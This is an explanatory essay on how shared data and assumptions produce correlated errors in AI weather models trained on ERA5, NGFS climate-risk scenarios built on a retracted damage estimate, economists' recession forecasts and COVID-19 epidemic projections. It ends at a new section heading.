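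Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025, *MAUSAM*) point out that practically all AI weather models are trained wholly or partly on ERA5. ERA5 combines past observations with short forecasts from one version of ECMWF's physics-based model. It used about 0.75 million observations a day for 1979 and 24 million for 2019. Where observations are scarce, ERA5 depends more on the physics-based model, so competing AI developers could all train the same errors into their systems.

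Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, found one such mistake by accident while studying six-hour forecasts for 2014 to 2016 by GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. On about 7% of mornings, ERA5's temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were higher than GraphCast's, typically by about 3°C and sometimes by 5°C.

The fault was in ERA5. Some Ethiopian stations often send no report at 9 a.m. local time but send one at noon. ERA5's system accepts reports up to three hours from the time it is analysing, so it compared the noon temperature with a first guess for 9 a.m. It usually rejected the report because the difference exceeded 7.5°C. On days when the temperature rose less, it accepted the report. Because few other stations were nearby, this made ERA5's temperatures too high over an area about 1,000 kilometres across.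 ECMWF's operational analysis, which supplies the starting conditions for its daily forecasts, contained the same error.

GraphCast had mostly learned to ignore the error. On mornings without it, GraphCast's forecasts for the region were only 0.14°C too warm. When a forecast started from a morning with faulty data, it was on average 0.15°C too cold six hours later, compared with 0.05°C otherwise. This suggests that occasional errors have little effect, because they conflict with the rest of the training data. An error that appeared in ERA5 every day would be much harder to detect, because a model would learn it as part of the region's climate.

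Tests against ERA5 can't reveal such mistakes, because ERA5 contains them too. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared seven AI models with 458 Indian weather stations and found errors 15–45% larger than those measured against ERA5. Some of that difference arises because a station measures one spot, while a model gives the average for an area about 25 kilometres wide. The rest could include errors that the models learned from ERA5, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

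### How similar the errors of AI models are

The most direct measurement of how strongly the models' errors correlate comes from Garg, Gergel and colleagues at the energy trader RWE and the computer company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), they ran ten AI models from 30 start dates spread over the four seasons. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, the average correlation between two models' error maps was 0.51 after one day, 0.60 after seven and 0.57 after fifteen. By the averaging formula, ten equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.60 reduce random error only as much as 1.6 independent models would.

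These correlations don't prove that the models learned the same mistakes. The team started all ten models from the same ERA5 data and judged them against ERA5. By the fifteenth day, forecasts also retain little information about the starting conditions. Even unrelated models would then have an error correlation of about 0.5, for the reason Abramowitz and colleagues give for climate models, and slightly more if their weather was smoother than real weather. The measured 0.57 is not far above that. The team included no physics-based models, so the results can't show whether AI models are more alike than physics-based ones.

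The results for extreme weather are more worrying. Garg and colleagues examined two heatwaves and two severe cold spells, including the Texas freeze of February 2021. In the cold spells, all the models predicted temperatures that were too mild. In five-day forecasts, each additional standard deviation of cold added 0.34 to 0.56 standard deviations to the error. If a standard deviation is 5°C, every additional 5°C of cold made the forecasts another 1.7 to 2.8°C too warm. Power companies that used different AI models would all have underestimated the demand for heating, and averaging the models' forecasts would not have removed the bias.

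The errors were smaller for the heatwaves, and AIFS had almost none of this bias in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. But it had one of the largest biases in the cold spells, so its good record in extreme heat would have been a poor guide to its performance in extreme cold.

*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts from Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction (AIWP) Models* (2024) compared the spread of hurricane forecasts from four AI models with the spread from four conventional ones. The AI models disagreed about the storms' paths almost as much as the conventional models did, which suggests that their spread can help forecasters judge uncertainty. They disagreed much less about wind strength, but their errors were very large, so a forecaster who took their agreement as a reason for confidence would have been badly misled.

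Newer systems have much smaller errors. *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes a correction to AIFS for storms whose winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. The average error for these storms was 71 knots without the correction and 21 with it, about the same as for the official forecasts (20) and DeepMind's model (24). All of them, including the human forecasters, tended to predict winds that were too weak. Every system underestimated the peak of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica at category 5 in October 2025. But according to Cangialosi and colleagues, the center's forecasters still predicted rapid intensification better that year than the models they consulted.

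## A shared official scenario: climate risk at central banks

Central banks that estimate the future cost of climate change must wait decades to check their models against results, unlike weather forecasters. Many of them use the same scenarios, from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS). In November 2024 the NGFS built one paper's estimate of economic damage into these scenarios, and the paper was retracted thirteen months later.

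The NGFS is a voluntary group of central banks and financial supervisors, which check whether banks and insurers are sound. It began in December 2017 and reported 147 members and 23 observers in December 2025 (NGFS, 2025). *NGFS Scenarios In Action* (Emambakhsh, 2026) lists the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan, the International Monetary Fund, the consultancy McKinsey and the data company Bloomberg among the users of the scenarios.

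### From climate policy to loan losses

The scenarios cover two kinds of risk. Physical risk comes from the warming itself, for example through failed harvests. Transition risk comes from the move away from fossil fuels, which could bankrupt a coal company. Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025), in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, describe how the long-term scenarios work:

1. Each of seven scenarios assumes a different climate policy. In "Current Policies", governments add nothing to the measures already in force, and the planet warms by about 3°C by 2100. In "Net Zero 2050", they act immediately and limit warming to 1.5°C.
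2. Three models of the economy, energy and land use calculate emissions and energy prices.
3. A climate model turns the emissions into global temperatures.
4. A damage function turns the warming into lost economic output.
5. A macroeconomic model called NiGEM turns these results into output, inflation and interest rates.

Supervisors or banks then estimate how many borrowers would default. Emambakhsh, who works at the ECB, describes an exercise there that covered about 2.3 million firms and 1,600 banks.

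All seven scenarios assume the same growth in population and income before climate damage. In Phase V, the fifth edition, one damage function produced the estimates of long-term physical damage, so a bank that ran every scenario through all three models would still have been exposed to any error in that function.

### Why supervisors want every bank to test the same scenarios

Suppose two banks report possible climate losses of $200 million and $500 million. If each designed its own scenario, a supervisor can't tell whether the second bank has riskier loans or just made gloomier assumptions. The Basel Committee had the same difficulty with banks' capital models. A common scenario removes this difficulty and lets the supervisor add up all the banks' losses. Few banks could build the chain of models needed for such a scenario themselves anyway.

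Emambakhsh advises users to adapt the scenarios to local conditions while keeping them internationally comparable. These aims conflict if a bank distrusts the damage function, because replacing it would make the bank's results hard to compare with anyone else's.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The NGFS insists that its scenarios are not forecasts. A scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, without estimating how likely they are, whereas a forecast is a prediction of what will happen, perhaps with a probability. Emambakhsh explains that the NGFS scenarios explore the "bookends of plausible futures", which need not be the most probable ones.

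This is a fair description of the policy assumptions, but the damage function produces conditional forecasts, such as "If the world warms by 2°C, output will be 15% lower." These can be wrong however the scenario is labelled.

Some users also turned the scenarios into forecasts. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, assigned them unequal probabilities. Investors have good reason to do this, because pricing an asset requires some view of which future is likely. It isn't clear how many banks did the same.

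### The estimate that Phase V adopted

In *The economic commitment of climate change*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) estimated the economic damage from climate change by using regression to link past growth in regions within countries to changes in temperature and rainfall. They included daily variability and extremes as well as yearly averages, and allowed one year's weather to affect growth for several years afterwards. The total effect of a change in climate is the sum of its effects in each of those years.

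Their central estimate was that world income in 2050 would be 19% lower than without climate change. With high emissions, the estimated loss reached about 62% by 2100. The NGFS valued the study's wider range of climate variables and saw its handling of lasting effects as a compromise between treating damage as temporary and treating it as permanent.

Projected losses in the NGFS scenarios roughly tripled, to 15% of world output by 2050 with 2°C of warming and 30% by 2100 with 3°C, according to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*. These losses are relative to the output the scenarios assume without climate damage, which grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050. Even after a 15% loss, world output would more than double.

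### Uzbekistan and the missing correlations

In August 2025 *Nature*, which had published the paper, printed two critiques of it. For the first, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang removed one country at a time from the data and repeated the analysis. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports that only removing Uzbekistan made a large difference. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100.

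The data wrongly showed Uzbekistan's output falling by almost 90% in 2000. According to *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where the authors work, the figures for 1995–1999 had been converted at the wrong exchange rates. The figures from 2000 onward came from another source, so output appeared to collapse where the two series met. One small country could affect the results this much because regression minimises squared errors, so a miss of 90 percentage points counts 900 times as much as a miss of 3.

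The second critique concerned uncertainty. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, pointed out that the paper treated regions of the same country as independent sources of evidence. He found an average correlation of 0.65 between the parts of their growth that the regression left unexplained. By the averaging formula, the roughly 20 regions per country in the data then provide only as much evidence as about 1.5 independent ones, at least if the whole country experiences the same changes in weather. When Schötz allowed for the correlation, the results were no longer statistically significant. The original paper's estimates of damage under high and low emissions were distinguishable from 2049 onward, but his were not distinguishable before 2100.

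The authors accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a control for long-term trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart.

| Version | Loss of world income by 2050 | Likely range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original paper | 19% | 11–29% |
| Original method without Uzbekistan | 6% | |
| Authors' revision | 17% | 6–31% |

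Hsiang objected that the authors had kept their answer by changing their method as well as their data. PIK replies that removing Uzbekistan from the revised analysis now gives estimates within the main uncertainty range, but that range runs from 6% to 31%, so falling within it isn't a demanding test.

Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision hadn't resolved his objection either, because regions can be linked by belonging to one economy, however far apart they are. The authors answered that the correlations fade with distance. In Schötz's own figures, they fade between countries but not within them. Regions of the same country have an average correlation of 0.65 when less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 when farther apart. A 500-kilometre limit therefore probably still makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

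On 3 December 2025 the authors retracted the paper, acknowledging that the changes were "too substantial for a correction". They plan to submit a new version for peer review.

### What the NGFS told users

The NGFS told users about the critiques in a notice on its website dated 22 August 2025. It added that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results" and that the revision still needed peer review. The central estimate had indeed changed little, but the notice did not mention that the critics' figure was less than a third of the original or that the likely range had widened.

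In November the NGFS (2025) listed which results depended on the paper, and its December statement added some detail:

| Output | Affected? |
| --- | --- |
| "Physical" and "combined" results from NiGEM in Phase V | Yes |
| Runs of REMIND-MAgPIE, one of the three models in step 2, that included physical damage | Yes |
| Changes in national output labelled "Kotz-Wenz" | Yes |
| Results for transition risk alone, including emissions | No |
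| Losses from droughts, heatwaves, cyclones and floods, which the NGFS had carried over from Phase IV | No |
| Local indicators in the Climate Impact Explorer, an online tool | No |
| Earlier editions and the separate short-term scenarios | No |

In its December statement, the NGFS told users to be aware of the retraction when interpreting Phase V. It promised an updated method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026, but didn't provide replacements for the affected numbers or tell users to stop using them. It also repeated that it accepts no liability and that banks remain responsible for managing their own risks. A bank could return to Phase IV, but the projected losses there are about a third as large.

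PIK belongs to the academic consortium that builds the scenarios. This makes an outside check more valuable, and the NGFS has set up an independent scientific advisory committee for future editions. PIK's membership doesn't show that the NGFS favoured the institute's paper, and Schötz also works there.

### Did any bank's requirements change?

There seems to be no documented case of a supervisor changing a bank's capital requirement because of the retracted estimate. Many well-known exercises couldn't have used it because they were based on earlier NGFS scenarios. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, links the exercises at the Bank of England, the ECB and the Bank of Canada with Phase II, Singapore's with Phase III, and Hong Kong's and Japan's with Phase IV. A later European exercise, on the EU's plan to cut emissions by 55% by 2030,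 drew on NGFS scenarios but tested only transition risk.

The *Daily Herald* reports that the American government, the World Bank and other institutions also used the paper's analysis and data for financial planning, but it doesn't identify any decision that the paper changed.

The damage was limited mainly because few binding decisions depended on the number. Before 2008, by contrast, a mistaken AAA rating directly determined how much capital a bank had to hold. Climate scenarios may become more binding. De Meulemeester (2026) reports in *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* that an updated guide for supervisors proposes tools such as capital buffers, extra capital that banks must hold against possible losses. If supervisors set buffers using scenario losses, a faulty damage function would change how much many banks can lend.

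In July 2026 the NGFS made improving its long-term and short-term scenarios a priority of its new strategy. *Scenario analysis of the impacts of acute physical shocks* (2026), an NGFS analysis of monetary policy from that month, took its physical shocks from the Phase IV scenarios. The NGFS list of publications up to 19 October 2026 contains no Phase VI scenarios. Because the long-term scenarios follow a two-year cycle, the retracted estimate remained in the latest edition for most of 2026.

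### Too high or too low?

Several critics, including Bearpark and his colleagues, think the adopted losses were too high. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents American banks, argued in 2026 that the method probably exaggerated damage by adding up effects over too many years without letting them fade. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* summarises this argument but defends the general size of the losses. EDHEC's own estimates, which use different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude as those of Kotz and colleagues. This agreement supports the view that the damage is serious, but it is too rough to show whether the loss is 6% or 17%.

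Other critics think standard estimates are much too low. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, cites a review in which economic papers put the average cost of 4°C of warming at only 4.2% of output. It argues that even Phase V understates the danger, because it relies on the relationship between climate and output over the past 40 years and leaves out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ocean current or an ice sheet. The NGFS acknowledges that it leaves out tipping points and sea-level rise. It also leaves out future adaptation, which would reduce the losses.

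Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner identify another, smaller source of underestimation in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*. They find that projections usually ignore differences in warming between seasons, and that including them increases the estimated damage to growth around mid-century by about 16%.

Somaiya and Holden (2026) say in *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, that the choice of damage function affects loss estimates more than the climate projections do. Using one function, in which warming reduces the level of output, they estimated losses of 0% to 7% across the full range of plausible temperatures. But economists disagree on whether warming reduces the level of output, its growth rate or both. A one-off loss of 1% leaves output 1% lower. If warming instead cuts annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, output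 is about 5% lower after fifty years, and the gap is still growing.

### One damage function or several

Suppose a hundred banks use an official function that predicts a 15% loss of output, and each assumes that its climate losses are proportional to lost output. If output actually falls by 5%, every bank overstates its losses threefold, and all of them may refuse loans to sound borrowers in hot countries. If it falls by 30%, every bank expects half the losses it will suffer and may hold too little capital. In both cases the banks make the same error, so comparing their results would not reveal it.

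The best argument for a common function is that many people check it, which makes its faults easier to find, as Hedden and Raghavan argue about shared algorithms. Anyone could download the paper's data and code, and its prominence gave critics a reason to do so. A hundred private functions might contain a hundred undiscovered mistakes, though these would partly cancel. But while a peer reviewer had found the paper's results hard to believe before publication, the critiques did not appear until after the NGFS had adopted them. The NGFS did so about seven months after the paper appeared, and the critiques followed nine months later.

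Publishing several functions would show users how uncertain the losses are, but supervisors would lose the single ranking of banks. In this invented example, one function bases damage on local temperatures and the other on the global average:

| | Loss with the local function | Loss with the global function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank lending in cool countries | $100 million | $400 million |
| Bank lending in hot countries | $300 million | $350 million |

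Which bank looks riskier depends on the function used. If banks could choose, each would be tempted to pick the function that makes it look safest, much as the creators of CDOs chose among rating agencies. A supervisor can prevent this by making every bank report results for every function. This requires more calculation, but it keeps banks comparable under each function. The supervisor still has to decide which function should determine a capital buffer.

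The functions would also need to be estimated from different data. Two functions based on the same regional output figures could both have contained the Uzbek error, and their agreement would have made the error look like a real result.

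## Shared information and pressure to agree: economists and missed recessions

Private economists forecast next year's growth without a scenario set by an official body. They work for competing banks and research firms, run different models and adjust the results by judgement, yet they have missed most recessions together.

A consensus forecast is the average of many economists' forecasts of the same quantity. Consensus Economics, a London firm, collects such forecasts from large panels, usually every month. Its forecasts of a year's growth run from January of the previous year to December of the year itself. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, notes that individual forecasters have had great difficulty beating the consensus consistently. Institutions therefore have good reason to rely on it.

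### How 153 recessions looked in advance

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared these forecasts with outcomes in 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies between 1992 and 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, and found 153 of them, about 12% of the 1,306 cases (one country in one year). It also examined the forecasts the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes each April and October. In the table, a recession counts as foreseen if output was forecast to fall.

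| Date of forecast | Foreseen by consensus | Foreseen by IMF | False alarms by consensus | Consensus growth forecast too high in recession years by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.85 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 | 4.82 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 | 27 | 2.01 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 | 33 | 0.41 points |

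Consensus forecasts made in April of the year before a recession missed all 70 recessions that occurred up to 2003. Forecasters did notice trouble as it approached, and they cut their forecasts between October and the following April in 147 of the 153 cases, but not by enough. In January 2008, for example, the consensus forecast was that the American economy would grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by almost 3%.

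Forty of the 153 recessions happened in 2009. Because a single global crisis accounts for more than a quarter of the total, the recessions are not all separate tests of forecasting.

The errors in the IMF and consensus forecasts had a correlation above 0.9 over all years, including those without a recession. By the averaging formula, two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.05 independent ones, so a finance ministry that checks one against the other learns very little. But part of this correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen.

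### How a reasonable forecast can miss most recessions

Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a normal year and falls by 2% in a recession. An economist who wants the smallest average squared error should forecast the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a recession has a 12% chance, the best forecast is growth of 2.4%. If the chance rises to 50%, it is still growth of 0.5%. The forecast falls below zero only when the chance exceeds 60%.

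Suppose ten countries each have a 50% chance of recession and five of them have one. The economist forecast growth of 0.5% for all ten, and so missed all five recessions despite having every probability right. A bank deciding how much to lend would have done better to ask for the probability of recession. A forecast of the most likely outcome, which the Bank of England has published, can give even less indication of the risk. If the chance of recession were 45%, that forecast would be growth of 3%.

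The large errors in recession years don't prove bias either. In the example, the forecasts are 2.5 points too high in the five countries with recessions and 2.5 points too low in the other five. Anyone who looks only at the recessions will find the economist too optimistic, even though the errors across all ten countries average zero.

Other results in An and colleagues' data are harder to excuse. Averaged over all years, growth forecasts started at about 3% for advanced economies and 4.5% for emerging ones, then drifted down over 24 months. Forecasts that use all the available information should not drift in a predictable direction, although the 2009 crisis probably accounts for part of the decline. The consensus also still missed 35 recessions in October of the year they occurred, but many of these forecasts must have been close, since the average error by then was only 0.41 points.

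### Late data, slow revisions and a pull toward normal growth

Forecasters who use different models still read the same official statistics. These arrive late, and statistical agencies often revise them. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) judges forecasts of British growth against data published about three years later, because early estimates can be misleading. The Bank's forecasts of growth and the labour market look better against the first estimates than against the revised ones, so some of their apparent error came from revisions to the data. Revisions can't explain every joint error, because forecasters have also missed consumer price inflation together, and the British statistics office doesn't revise that figure.

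Slow updating is another possible cause. If forecasters used new information fully, one revision would not help to predict the next. An and colleagues found that when the consensus fell by one point between October and April, it tended to fall by another 0.35 points between April and October. The figure for the IMF was 0.21. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) tested for such delays in American and international surveys and found evidence of them almost everywhere.

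A consensus forecast can be slow to change even if every forecaster is behaving sensibly. Suppose a hundred economists all start from a forecast of 3% growth, and each then finds separate evidence about the coming year. The evidence points to −1% on average, but each economist's own evidence is unreliable, so each gives it only half the weight. Their average forecast is then 1%. Averaging cancels the noise in the evidence, but it still leaves half the weight on the original 3% forecast, which was justified only because each economist's evidence was noisy. Someone who could see all the evidence together would forecast about −1%.

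In this example, a user could correct the consensus by moving it further from 3%. This would be a mistake if the economists had all relied on the same faulty growth figure, because their combined evidence would then be no better than one person's.

Slow updating seems to explain ordinary years better than recessions. In recession years, the link between successive revisions of the consensus fell from 0.35 to about 0.09, which An and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. They conclude that forecasters are not slow to update in recessions. The estimate is imprecise, so that conclusion is a little strong, but the result suggests that many forecasters missed recessions because the decisive news came late.

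Many economic models also assume that growth returns to its usual rate after a disturbance. Such models would miss booms as well as recessions, and An and colleagues found that forecasters missed both. They defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, the consensus forecast was about 1.5 percentage points too low. Sudden financial crises don't seem to be the main reason forecasters miss recessions, because the pattern hardly changed when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis.

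### The safety of being wrong in company

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may rationally copy one another and ignore their own private information. Their model is about investment decisions, but the reasoning also applies to forecasts. It assumes that able people tend to see the same truth while less able ones are misled in different ways, so employers take agreement as a sign of ability. In a published comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that copying can arise even without this assumption, except in special cases.

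An invented example shows how strong the incentive to agree can be. An economist believes a recession has a 60% chance, but every competitor predicts growth. An economist who is wrong alone has a 30% chance of being fired, compared with 5% for one who is wrong along with everyone else. Predicting a recession therefore carries a 12% risk of being fired (40% of 30%), and predicting growth a 3% risk (60% of 5%). The economist predicts growth to protect their job, so the consensus forecast doesn't reflect their belief that a recession is likely.

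It is much harder to show that this happens often. An and colleagues take the missed booms as some evidence that forecasters lacked information rather than incentives. The missed booms are evidence against a special reluctance to predict bad news, but herding could still explain them, because economists who stay close to the group will miss booms too. The IMF's similar record suggests that the pressures of private employment are not the main cause, although IMF economists can read the consensus before they publish. A better test would compare economists' anonymous forecasts with those they make under their own names.

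### Inflation in 2021 and the recession that did not come

Inflation began to rise around the world in 2021, and central banks largely failed to predict how far it would go. The Bank of England at first treated the increase as temporary. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?* suggests that the Bank probably relied too much on "anchored expectations", the idea that people would keep expecting inflation to return to its target.

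In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He compared the Bank's forecasts with those of six other central banks and private forecasters. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error of year-ahead inflation forecasts for those with comparable data.

| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | April 2021–September 2023 |
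| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England | 0.64 points | 4.60 points |
| Consensus for the UK | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

The Bank of England's errors in forecasting British inflation had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the consensus forecast. Bernanke thinks correlated errors around the world suggest that global shocks, such as the war in Ukraine, were the main cause. He adds that if poor methods contributed, central banks in general had the same weaknesses. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

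The Bank of England's later evaluation partly separates the errors caused by unexpected shocks from other forecasting errors. British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. When Bank staff reran the old forecast with actual energy prices, about half of the error disappeared. Other global factors accounted for most of the rest. But the Bank also repeatedly underestimated inflation after 2022, and the shocks don't fully explain those errors. Strong wage growth had fed back into prices, and companies may have changed how they set prices.

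In *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025) argue that the Bank's shortest-range forecasts repeatedly missed in the same direction, and that a quick correction for this would have produced accurate forecasts. However, they designed the correction after the event, and it would need testing on periods when a run of similar errors was only chance.

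The mistaken forecasts probably affected decisions. All seven central banks began to raise interest rates in late 2021 or early 2022, a response that Bernanke considers relatively slow in hindsight. Goodhart and Pradhan attribute the policy mistakes of the American, European and British central banks in 2021 and 2022 largely to forecasting errors.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about growth. In late 2022 many economists expected an American recession in 2023, but the economy grew by more than 2%. In November 2022 the Bank of England forecast a long, mild British recession, which according to Bernanke did not occur either. He attributes the error partly to assumptions the Bank takes from outside, including a path for interest rates based on market prices.

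These episodes show that economists will predict a recession when the case for one is widely accepted, as it was in 2022, when interest rates were rising quickly. They leave open whether the economists were copying one another or responding to the same evidence. A year of growth also doesn't refute a forecast that put the chance of recession at 60%.

### What the Bank of England has changed

Bernanke found outdated software and serious shortcomings in the Bank's main economic model, COMPASS. He also criticised "incrementalism", the habit of making each forecast by slightly adjusting the previous one. This makes slow updating routine, because staff have to justify a large change but not a small one. He recommended that staff regularly investigate their forecast errors, and that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and give its central forecast less prominence.

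The Bank of England has adopted much of this. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that uses several models and kinds of evidence. The central forecast previously represented the "best collective judgement" of the committee that sets interest rates. Now a majority only has to agree that it is a reasonable baseline. Since November 2025 each member has also been able to explain their own view in the published minutes, which should make private doubts more visible.

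In April 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East that had raised energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, warned against relying on scenarios alone. In *Central reservations* (2026), he points out that staff build each scenario by changing parts of a central forecast, whether or not it is published, so a mistake in that forecast spreads to all of them. Scenarios from one institution can therefore share a bias, as forecasts from different institutions can. According to Taylor, the Bank's errors were one-sided again from February 2025 to February 2026, this time with inflation lower than forecast. He blames this partly on the Bank's use of market interest rates as an assumption, which he wants it to reconsider. Work on the models was still unfinished in June 2026.

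In July 2026, the Bank of England restored its central forecast, alongside two scenarios. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month projected inflation of 3.2% in the last quarter of the year. Inflation reached 3.5% in September, after energy prices rose further, and in November the Bank expected it to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. Better models could hardly have prevented this revision, because the Bank takes its energy prices from the futures market, where traders agree prices for later delivery. Ten different models that all use those prices will miss the same jump in energy prices. A scenario with higher energy prices at least shows how such a jump would affect inflation.

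### What disagreement between forecasters reveals

Newspapers often treat a narrow range of forecasts as a sign that the future is fairly certain. But disagreement is only one part of uncertainty. If each forecaster states a range of possible outcomes, and someone combines these ranges with equal weights, then:

total variance = average variance of the individual forecasts + disagreement

Suppose three economists forecast growth of 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.1%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average individual variance is 2.25, while the disagreement, measured as the variance of the three central forecasts, is less than 0.01. The economists give almost the same central figure, but each thinks it could easily be wrong by more than a point. Someone who saw only the three central figures would miss nearly all the uncertainty.

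An and colleagues cite research on seven large economies, which found that forecasters disagreed significantly more about growth in recession years. Rising disagreement is therefore a reasonable sign of trouble, but it may appear only once the recession has begun.

Disagreement can also make the average more accurate. In 2020 the Bank of England and private forecasters disagreed about how Britain would emerge from the pandemic. For one quarter of 2021, the Bank overestimated annual growth by around 10 percentage points and the private consensus underestimated it by about as much. Averaging the two would have given a nearly perfect forecast. For inflation in the same period, their errors were almost identical, so averaging would have made little difference.

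The Bank bases the uncertainty ranges in its charts on its past errors instead of on disagreement. The ranges therefore reflect errors that all forecasters made together, but only those that have already happened. The typical error of the Bank's one-year inflation forecasts was 0.6 points in 2015–2019 and 3.7 points in 2022–2025. A range based only on the earlier period would have been about six times too narrow for the later one.

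## A few epidemic models and the forecast hubs of COVID-19

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, epidemic modellers had about two months of data on the new virus, and only a few groups had a model ready to use. A year later, dozens of teams were forecasting the American epidemic every week. The pandemic is therefore a test of how much having more models protects against correlated failures.

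### What Report 9 assumed and projected

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London published a study of how far measures such as closing schools could reduce deaths. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, adapted a simulation built for pandemic influenza. It places virtual people in households, schools and workplaces, where they can infect one another. These were the main assumptions:

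- At the start, each infected person infects 2.4 others on average. The team also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.
- One infection leads to the next after an average of 6.5 days.
- About 0.9% of infected people die, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%.
- About 4.4% of infected people need a hospital bed, and 30% of those need critical care.

The team then compared three strategies for Great Britain:

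| Strategy | Projected deaths |
| --- | --- |
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: the sick isolate, their households quarantine and people over 70 keep their distance | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: everyone keeps their distance, the sick isolate, households quarantine, and schools and universities close whenever critical care cases pass a threshold | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years |

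The report projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States without any measures. Mitigation would still have required about eight times as many critical care beds as either country could provide, so the report recommended suppression.

The figure of 510,000 deaths depends mostly on how many people catch the virus and what share of them die. In the simulation, 81% of people catch it. If 0.9% of them die, a population of 65 million has about 470,000 deaths, which is close to the simulated result. A fatality rate of 0.4% would give about 210,000 deaths, and 1.4% about 740,000. A second model with quite different simulated households would have projected a similar toll if it had used the same fatality rate, so its agreement would not have been evidence that the rate was right.

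### How far two governments relied on it

The British government introduced advisory restrictions on the day Report 9 appeared and a mandatory lockdown a week later. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course on coronavirus* (2020) quotes the BBC calling the report the "crucial piece of evidence" behind the change. But officials already knew about the projected death toll. The Reuters journalists Grey and MacAskill describe a paper of 2 March in which the government's committee of epidemic modellers warned of more than 500,000 deaths. The newer information was about hospitals. Earlier plans had assumed half as much demand for critical care, and the health service had only just become more certain about how many beds it could add.

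The committee, SPI-M-O, included several universities. In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) told Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic that Imperial was never the government's only source. He also wrote that in the early months only Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had well-developed models of how restrictions would affect the virus.

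*Trump and the Coronavirus Death Projections* (2020), an article by FactCheck.org, describes a similar influence in the United States. Imperial shared its projections with the White House about a week before publication. On 16 March the White House coordinator, Deborah Birx, cited "new information coming out from a model" when the government advised against gatherings of ten or more people. President Trump cited the 2.2 million figure on 29 March as he extended the guidelines. However, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already modelled scenarios with 200,000 to 1.7 million deaths. According to SouthGATV's *US, UK coronavirus strategies shifted following UK epidemiologists’ ominous report*, Ferguson told CNN that he didn't know how much his report had influenced American decisions. Both governments seem to have acted on Report 9, but neither relied on it alone to recognise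 the danger.

A witness told the inquiry that none of the British committee's early core models included care homes or hospitals, according to a summary by NHS Providers, which represents English hospital trusts. The modellers had adapted them from influenza models, which focus on schools because children drive the spread of influenza. Ferguson says that he and a colleague stressed infection control in care homes in February 2020, but his group did not add care homes to its main models until May. Comparing the models would not have exposed the gap, because all of them had it.

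By the end of March the White House was also using a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The early version fitted a bell-shaped curve to reported deaths rather than simulating infections, and it took much of the curve's shape from places where the epidemic was further along. Michigan Public (2020) quotes Birx explaining that the model applied information from New York and New Jersey to other states. The projections for those states were therefore far from independent. If deaths fell more slowly than they had risen, the model would underestimate the toll almost everywhere.

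### Projections under an assumed policy

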